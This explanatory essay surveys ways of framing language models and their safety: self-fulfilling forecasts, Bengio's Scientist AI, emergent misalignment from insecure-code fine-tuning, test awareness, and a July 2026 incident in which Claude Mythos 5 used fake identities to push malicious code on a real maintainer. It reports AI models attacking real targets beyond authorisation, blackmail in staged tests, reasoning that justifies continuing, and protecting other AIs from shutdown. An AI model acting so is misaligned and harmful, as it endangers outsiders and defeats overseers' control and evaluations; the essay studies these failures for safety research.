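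The proposal is incomplete because prediction alone doesn't determine what the model will do. Suppose a model predicts that it will refuse a request with probability b, and its reply is then drawn from that prediction. It will refuse with probability b, so the prediction is correct whatever b is. If the model also acts to keep its average loss low, it will favour predictable replies, since the loss is 1 bit at b = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at b = 0.99 or b = 0.01. Always refusing and always complying are equally good by this measure, so something else must determine which it does, such as habits from training or the model's beliefs about itself. The post acknowledges that it lacks a full account of this. The proposal also has trouble explaining long-term goals, because a future Olympic champion probably doesn't expect a medal when they start training.

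If the proposal is right, a model's picture of itself matters for safety because it partly determines what the model is like. The post cites an experiment in which changing the identity given to a model in its system prompt altered its harmful choices about as much as changing its stated goal did. It also suggests watching for models that play down how much they know about themselves, which could be an early sign of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. But focusing on self-prediction risks neglecting the role of reward. Reinforcement learning can favour an action because it succeeded, even if the model had considered it unlikely, and self-prediction adds little to explaining such a case.

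The table pairs each framing with one that people easily confuse with it, and gives an observation that would help to separate them.

| Framing | Risk it puts first | Easily confused with | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | People trust fluent text | Simulator | Whether the model copes with a situation that has no close match in its data |
| Oracle or tool | Wrong answers, or harm done in pursuit of right ones | Role-player | Whether its answer to a factual question changes with the character the prompt suggests |
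| Simulator | The prompt brings out a dangerous character | Predictor | Whether the network's activations step through the process behind a text or reach the outcome another way |
| Predictor | The network knows more than any of its characters | A network that has become its character | Whether it repeats mistakes that it has learned the character makes |
| Role-player | A player distorts the part | Simulator | Whether the same aims persist across unrelated roles |
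| Operating system | The Assistant has bad intentions | Router | Whether an assistant that denies knowing one event still knows others from the same years |
| Shoggoth | Alien goals override the Assistant | Router | Whether it ever pursues a goal without speaking as any recognisable character |
| Self-predictor | A bad self-image comes true | Agent with fixed goals | Whether changing its beliefs about itself changes its aims when its rewards and instructions stay the same |

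## Could a system that only predicts still be dangerous?

Pre-training scores a network on documents that already exist, so it never rewards the network for making the world easier to predict. This is the main reason to think a pure predictor is safer than an agent. Agents with very different goals can all benefit from money, computing power and staying switched on, but none of these would lower a network's loss in pre-training.

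A network might be trained on documents that each ask a question, where half continue with "no" and a full stop, and half with "yes" and one of eight equally likely words. If it gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent, its average loss is 1 bit on the answer and 1.5 bits on what follows. Raising "no" to 90 per cent would increase the loss on the answer to 1.74 bits without making the rest easier to predict, because half the documents would still say "yes". But if training scored the network on text it had generated itself, the same change would cut the total loss from 2.5 bits to 0.77. The case for safety therefore covers pre-training, but not later training in which a model's own outputs affect its score.

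### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

Researchers often call a next-token predictor myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes three meanings of the word, only one of which describes what pre-training rewards.

Pre-training discourages the kind of short-sightedness in which a system never considers the future, because predicting a strong player's next chess move may require working out the opponent's replies several moves ahead.

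Pre-training also discourages another kind of short-sightedness, in which a system computes only what helps with the next token. In a transformer, later predictions can draw on activations from earlier tokens, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to help with later tokens. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". A network of limited size may even give up some accuracy on the next token to do better later in the document. The post describes an informal experiment that removed this incentive from four transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with four ordinary transformers, the smallest lost little accuracy, but the larger ones lost more.

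The third meaning is consequence-blindness, or ignoring the effects of one's own outputs, and it is the one that pre-training rewards. One commenter illustrated it with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A network has to predict the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. It could write 55.0000000000034 to record the ninth number, 34, which it needs for the addition. But this would make its first prediction less accurate, and it wouldn't help with the second, because the network makes that prediction from the document's text, where the tenth number is still 55. The network can still prepare for later predictions by keeping 34 in its activations, but it gains nothing by altering the text.

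The argument is about what training rewards, and a trained network may have habits that training never rewarded. The argument is also weaker when the training text includes the output of similar models, because the text then depends partly on how such networks behave. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) thought pre-training was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent posing as a predictor, partly because prediction is such a simple objective. They hoped that examining networks' internals could provide further assurance. The dangers described next would remain even if the network were exactly the predictor its developers wanted.

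### Acting on a prediction of a dangerous agent

If a system predicts the commands a thief would type and a program runs them, the theft really happens. This is possible even if the system makes its predictions without regard to their consequences. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a system predicting power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions, which serve the person being simulated rather than the network.

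A network that only predicts could be dangerous without being more capable than a person. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher who tries their best to do whatever a malicious superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival. To be dangerous in this way, a model only has to understand that a malicious AI could exist and what it might try.

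Developers already let models run commands, so the less certain part of this argument is how often a dangerous character would appear. That depends on the prompt, the post-training and perhaps the descriptions of AI in the training text.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the event it describes. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, investors use a model to predict a share price. The model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls because they sold.

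A bank run shows why there can be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose depositors trust a model that publishes the probability of their bank failing this month. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, most leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is 30 per cent or above, so many withdraw their money that the chance rises to 99 per cent. The model would therefore be accurate if it published either 5 or 99 per cent.

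| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 50% | 99% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

Forecasts of a 5 per cent and a 99 per cent chance that the bank fails are both self-consistent, because publishing either one makes it correct. A system that chose the forecast with the lowest expected loss would publish 99 per cent and cause the collapse, because the outcome is more certain at 99 per cent than at 5 per cent.

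Hubinger and colleagues worry about this preference for predictable outcomes because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People could refuse to act on forecasts that look bad, but this would favour futures that merely look good. Refusing can also be irrational for an individual. A depositor who sees the 99 per cent forecast is better off withdrawing, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

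Developers could commit in advance to ignoring some forecasts, chosen by a random number generator, and ask the model what would happen in a case where nobody reads its answer. This removes the forecast's direct effect on events, but another AI might guess the forecast and publish it. The request might also be so strange that the model assigns a significant probability to somebody having tampered with the random numbers. Developers could instead ask only about the past, which a forecast can't change. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI at all.

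A pre-trained network probably would not search for the most predictable outcome. Nothing in its training text teaches it either to account for its own influence or to ignore it, so its behaviour depends on how it generalises. A network that continued the text as if from an old newspaper would not search for self-consistent answers. It could still cause harm by accident, because a careless forecast of 40 per cent would also start the run.

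### Requests for work beyond human ability

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use predictors for difficult research, including AI safety research, by describing a situation in which somebody has produced good work and having the model predict that work. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI pursue what people intend), and it replied that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research organisation, the model wrote the introduction to a report that supposedly contained one.

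The more impressive the requested work, the less likely a person wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by computers in 2022. Similarly, a model asked for a complete solution to alignment, dated next year, might predict that an AI is the most likely author. That AI might be misaligned and have published the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The model would then predict the manipulative text, even if no such AI existed.

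Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to there being a malicious AI that would produce the requested document. If people had a 10 per cent chance of producing it, the chance that the AI wrote it would be about 1 per cent. If people had only a one in 100,000 chance, it would be about 99 per cent. Requesting a document that people are less likely to produce therefore makes a malicious author more likely, even though the one in 1,000 estimate stays the same.

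Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies:

| Remedy | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it | Most useful work can't take this form |
| Describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for example after a war | People become likelier authors | The malicious AI may already exist and have faked the evidence |
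| Use only older training text | Powerful AI was less likely to exist then | The model has less data and can answer fewer questions |
| Divide the work into small tasks and run them separately | People could plausibly do each task | More runs give more chances of a bad one |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn never to predict an AI author | Some text may get through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
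| Ask for no more than people could do | A human author remains plausible | It gives up the model's greater abilities |

Hubinger and colleagues thought careful prompts could extend the safe range from what an ordinary person could do to what any conceivable group of people could do, but no further.

Much depends on whether the malicious AI can and would produce whatever document the user describes. If it did so only one time in 1,000, its share in the second case would fall from 99 to 9 per cent. Developers also now get advanced work mainly by rewarding correct results and letting models reason at length, rather than by describing an imaginary author. Hubinger and colleagues thought fine-tuned models might still behave as predictors, but the tests in which post-training shifted a model's predictions towards the Assistant's preferences make that less certain.

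### A harmful plan from a system without goals

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a model with no goals, no memory and only a few seconds of thought at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

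In the story, the user doesn't run the program the model suggested. If the user had, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. Or one copy of the model might have identified poor coordination among the copies and written code to improve it. Later copies could have added a shared database, error handling and a way to shut down less efficient branches. The result would have been an agent that pursued paperclips relentlessly, even though the underlying model had no goal of making paperclips and suggested the program because it was a good answer to the question. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at finding effective plans, and that agents are the most effective plan available.

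Many products now call a model repeatedly and run the code it writes, as in the first part of the story. The jump from a crude script to a self-improving system is much less well supported. Veedrac assumes that the model has better intuition than any human who ever lived, and that the many errors in such a script don't stop it. A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objected to treating agency and the ability to find good plans as independent, calling this clearly false on any reasonable definition. If the critic is right, a model that can produce such plans might already be somewhat agent-like. That would weaken Veedrac's explanation of the danger without making the plan much safer to run.

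### Bengio's case for a better predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks prediction can be a safe foundation for advanced AI if the system predicts what is true rather than what people would write. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but no goals and very limited means to act.

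*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. First, software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. Only text such as direct measurements, proofs and program outputs appears as plain fact.

The network then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. When it explains why an author wrote that the Earth is flat, it must allow for the possibility that the Earth really is flat. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even many such authors need not convince the system, because a shared false belief may explain their writing better than the Earth being flat. A user could then ask whether a claim is true rather than what somebody would say about it, which would avoid much of the problem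 of the malicious author.

A separate program has the network estimate how likely an answer is to cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if that risk is too far above the risk of giving no answer. Training is designed never to select a network according to what happened after people used its answers.

In the bank example, the network would estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. The outer program would then use written rules, which auditors could inspect, to choose among the forecasts that would come true if issued. But those rules would have to favor forecasts in which the bank stays solvent, so the complete system would still be steering the outcome, even if the network was not.

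The paper's main safety result is a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 20 false safety judgements, and a network made each one independently one time in ten, it would make all 20 only once in 10²⁰ times. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the harm.

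The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of C and R, which the paper argues for but does not measure. A network with a hidden goal would make correlated errors, so the calculation for independent errors would not apply. The paper accepts that such a network could in principle keep some knowledge that it cannot put into words. The paper also specifies what the rewriting software must do but does not supply a finished method. Its guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

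Those tests matter because the complete system is still under development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. According to LawZero, Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to the work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system would first be used as a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents do and blocks dangerous actions.

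Critics doubt that a predictor can be kept from becoming an agent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D pointed out that a program which classifies chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. He also expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, whether or not its designers intended this. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises another version of Veedrac's problem, in which the system is asked how to cure cancer and might answer that somebody should build an agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports two practical objections, that the design may be less sound in practice than in theory and that it may arrive too late to matter.

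Bengio himself now plans to build an agent from the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. He told 80,000 Hours that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He proposes basing both on the same predictor, which would reject questions when it detects that its estimates are unreliable. This protects against errors that the predictor can detect, but an agent searching through many actions might still find one that the predictor misjudges with high confidence.

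### Byrnes's case that imitation keeps models mild

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, thinks present language models are fairly safe because they imitate people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how an AI could found a successful company or invent a new science. Random actions would almost never succeed, so the AI must have some way to find the right ones. Byrnes knows of two ways that work in practice. The AI can search for actions that bring about a desired outcome, which he calls consequentialism, or it can copy what skilled people do.

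Byrnes argues that searching for outcomes produces ruthless behaviour unless developers find a way to prevent it. A rule such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Imitation avoids this by default because the people being imitated are mostly not ruthless. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, a claim he also defended in *Foom & Doom* (2025).

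He doesn't expect this protection to last. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence as imitators, so developers will get there either with another kind of AI or by making language models search for outcomes.

Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. He asks whether they would invent new sciences and industries, as humans did without outside help, and thinks present models couldn't. They may have learned what people know before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not how to get from one to the other in a field nobody has invented yet. To make lasting progress, the models would have to judge new ideas by their results, because keeping whatever seemed right would let errors build up. As they learned more this way, the influence of the original human text would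 fade.

One objection is that reinforcement learning already contributes more than Byrnes allows. He cites Yue and colleagues and Karan and Du as evidence that pre-training supplies most of the ability, but that evidence is less convincing on harder problems, where changing how tokens were sampled did not match the gains from further training. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which came after his post, also make it harder to argue that language models can't get far beyond human work. But the proofs fit his argument in another way, since proof checkers evaluate ideas by their results. They don't test the sealed box, because people chose the problems and sometimes guided the work.

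Other commenters questioned whether learning from results has to make a system ruthless, since humans pursue outcomes too and most are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he says nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. One commenter suggested that models may already have acquired something similar by imitation. Another proposed continuing to train a model's character throughout its later learning, and thought this would more likely than not keep such systems benign. Byrnes doubts that such a character would survive unlimited learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) expresses a similar doubt, arguing that Claude's fairly human character would not develop into a superintelligence as a human's would.

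Bengio agrees with Byrnes about the danger of rewarding outcomes, but sees imitation as a second source of danger. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he points out that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals, and that the patterns a model learns carry those goals. Self-preservation is a common theme in the training text. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by reward but natural for a system that imitates people.

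These claims about imitation are compatible. Most people want to stay alive, and most don't cheat every time they could get away with it, so a model that imitates people could acquire both tendencies. Bengio and Byrnes differ more over what to build. Bengio wants to remove the imitation and add agency later under explicit controls, but an agent that chooses actions by how likely they are to achieve a goal is a consequentialist in Byrnes's sense. If Byrnes is right, removing the imitation would also remove what now keeps models mild, and safety would depend on the controls.

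## When an assistant misbehaves, is it playing a part?

If models absorb people's self-interest along with their restraint, as Bengio and Byrnes suggest, some of the models' misbehaviour should resemble that of characters in the training text, and in minor cases it does. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the human characters that a network draws on when it produces the Assistant. The same explanation might seem to cover more serious cases, such as a model threatening people or attacking a stranger's computer, and it can sound reassuring because actors don't commit the crimes they portray.

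### Insecure code and a hostile assistant

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on simple programming tasks in which the assistant's replies contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but their replies also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, and expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model for programming. The effect did not appear when the replies contained secure code. It also did not appear when the data presented the insecure code as educational, so the vulnerabilities alone did not cause the hostility.

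Marks and colleagues explain this with their persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips a vulnerability into another person's program is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may well be malicious. Training on many replies that do this therefore shifts the Assistant towards a malicious character, who also behaves badly in other conversations.

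Suppose a network assigns a 99 per cent chance to the Assistant being helpful and a 1 per cent chance to it being malicious. A helpful character would put an unrequested vulnerability in one of every 1,000 programs, and a malicious character would put one in half of its programs. After a single vulnerable program, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it equally often, and the chance would have stayed at 1 per cent. The calculation shows why the user's request could matter so much, although fine-tuning doesn't literally perform it and changes a network gradually over many examples.

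Developers can use this to prevent the effect. In inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers described in 2025, developers keep the insecure replies but change the users' messages to ask openly for insecure code. Models trained this way don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in the school play, and learns to act rather than to bully. Developers can only use the method for faults they know are in the data, because the messages have to ask for them.

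Evidence from inside GPT-4o also supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. A feature they called the "toxic persona" controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The model behaved worse when they strengthened it and better when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on pre-training documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning apparently made the model rely more on something it had already learned from text about people. Chen and colleagues similarly found that training data could shift a model along their persona vectors.

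### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to an erosion of safety training. On that view, the hostility was there all along, and fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the post-training that suppressed it. Both explanations could be partly right, since post-training may work by making hostile characters less likely. A base model has no safety training to lose, so if fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more hostile too, erosion can't be the whole explanation.

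Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and its output then included the claim that the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. This is hard to explain as erosion of safety training, which has nothing to do with the number of states. Marks and colleagues conclude that training on the old names raised the probability the network assigned to the Assistant living in the nineteenth century.

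But the model may have inferred a time period without inferring a character who lives in it. Old bird names and a count of 38 states appear in the same old books, and vulnerable code and hostile talk may appear on the same web forums. A network that had learned only which kinds of text occur together could produce both results. The "toxic persona" feature is better evidence for a character, since it responds to how people speak and affects how the model behaves. But a feature that responds to unpleasant quotations need not represent a complete person with beliefs and plans.

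### Stories about AI

Post-training teaches a network that the Assistant is an AI, and the training text contains many descriptions of how AIs behave. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and reasoned about how to keep the goal hidden. It then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

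Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged a goal of making them. The opening words also implied that a secret goal existed, so the model only had to supply a plausible one. This is good evidence that the network draws on stories about AI, but very weak evidence that Claude had any hidden goal. However, Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

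Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether such text affects a model's choices. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture. For another, they removed most text about AI by discarding about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture with about 1 per cent artificial documents added. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, showed AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

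The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one bad one. In a typical question, the model was designing its successor and had to choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 questions, and the artificial documents covered the scenarios in these. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, as a share of the questions.

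| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. This effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

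The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is weaker. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the bad one half the time, and the ordinary model's rate of 45 per cent is close to having no preference. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised the rate only to 51 per cent, even with an average of 2,780 documents for every article question. A model that had learned to imitate those AIs would have chosen the bad action most of the time. The better comparison is between the ordinary model and the one that saw little text about AI, whose rates differed by 14 to 18 percentage points.

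All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. When a system prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 34 per cent of the article questions and the model trained on good examples did so on 9 per cent, so the effect of the good examples lasted. Unexpectedly, the model trained on bad examples also chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Other ways of adding the bad examples did produce lasting increases in how often the model chose the bad action.

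Developers could add the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training, which gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. But these were small models choosing between two written options, and picking the right option in a question about power-seeking is much easier than giving up on a task after hours of failed attempts.

### The July 2026 test

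On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI reviewed 122 runs of the task by several models. In ten of them, a model had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking.

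In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. After trying permitted methods and failing, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

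Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" in its written reasoning, as if they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI did not know how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it had been playing a hacking game in good faith, evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider should have made it stop.

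In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the run without internet access. Another program invented the results of each action. Each replay began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and let the model continue. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. With all 16 statements added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

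The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the situation. After about four of the added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. The network could therefore draw the right conclusion from the information when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion while working on the task.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the victim alone. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still a worrying failure rate for an explicit order, although the summary is an unusual place to put one.

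### When the warning came

Anthropic's own replays show that information about harm can deter the model if it comes early enough. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started early in the run, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier writing. Once the attack was under way, similar evidence made little difference. The model stopped in 2 per cent of unedited replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes the model's persistence to a kind of "momentum".

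Timing probably explains much of the difference from AISI's result, since AISI began its replays when the malicious code was ready to submit. Anthropic also wrote the information into the model's own reasoning, where the model may have treated it as a conclusion it had already reached, whereas AISI added facts to a summary and left the model to interpret them.

Mythos 5 often interpreted its situation poorly. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant must be bait, though many human programmers keep such files. It also took the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. One explanation ended, "This is challenge authorship, not coincidence." The model was treating an ordinary software project as a puzzle that somebody had designed in every detail.

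That is how a contestant in a hacking competition might think, so the role-play framing describes the reasoning well. But Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of plainly invalid argument in models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were only confused, it should sometimes have made mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it continue with the task.

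Anthropic had already revised its explanation of similar behaviour. In July it reported three other incidents in which Claude models attacked real targets, and said the models seemed to have thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after more analysis and a fourth incident, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as simulated, but separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them single pieces of the same evidence. During the incident, Mythos 5 also sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. When questioned later, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

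These results don't establish what the network represented at each moment, but they make an honest mistake about the environment less likely, because such a mistake shouldn't depend on who will read the answer. Another model in the September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company, so the defence that it thought it was playing a game doesn't cover its attack. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, attacks became significantly less frequent.

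### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can't settle whether an act was role play just by running more tests, because models increasingly recognise tests, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will be hurt, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model that realises someone is testing its conduct may behave unusually well.

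Järviniemi and colleagues found both kinds in a larger evaluation of eight models. They used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
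| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32 per cent attack rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would attack a target it took to be real, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 produced such statements in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and described the internet services it was using as real more often than as simulated.

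The newest Anthropic models look far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Its successors may have improved because Anthropic trained them better, because they were better at spotting the test, or both. The zeros also don't rule out a low rate of attacks. AISI gave Opus 5.5 300 runs, and a model that attacked in 1 per cent of cases would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many independent runs without attacking once.

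GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mainly practical obstacles. The same was true of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and both of the newer OpenAI models mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because it can't open an account may not stop when it can, so a low rate of attempts is weaker evidence of safety when it results from obstacles than when it results from objections to the attack itself.

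Written reasoning reveals only part of what a model recognises. In April, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Mythos Preview had suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic had found the suspicion by examining the network's internal activity. In audits of the later Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found that such recognition had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. On LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the recognition had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for this effect.

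### Scenes that call for a crime

A staged test can also produce misbehaviour because it reads like a story. Suppose a model is given office emails in which an executive plans to shut it down, and one email mentions the executive's affair. In fiction, a secret introduced early usually matters later, so a network trained on fiction might predict blackmail as the next step in the plot, even if its assistant would never blackmail anyone in a real office. Gemini's remark that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario" suggests that this can happen.

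This is a serious objection to treating the rate of blackmail in such a test as the rate to expect in real use. Real inboxes contain thousands of irrelevant messages, and most affairs mentioned in them have nothing to do with the next decision. A fairer test would place the secret among other details, or compare how the model behaves when the secret is useful and when it is not.

The objection does not show that the behaviour is limited to fictional scenarios. Anthropic's post on staged tests of models from six developers also describes a real case, which nobody had designed to end in coercion. A volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In July, Mythos 5 went further and treated a real stranger's project as if someone had designed it as a puzzle. If models expect real events to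 follow the conventions of a story, a tendency to give stories their expected endings is itself a risk.

### Cause, recurrence and harm

Role play may explain why an assistant misbehaved, but we would still need to find out whether it would do the same when the stakes are real, and how much harm that would cause.

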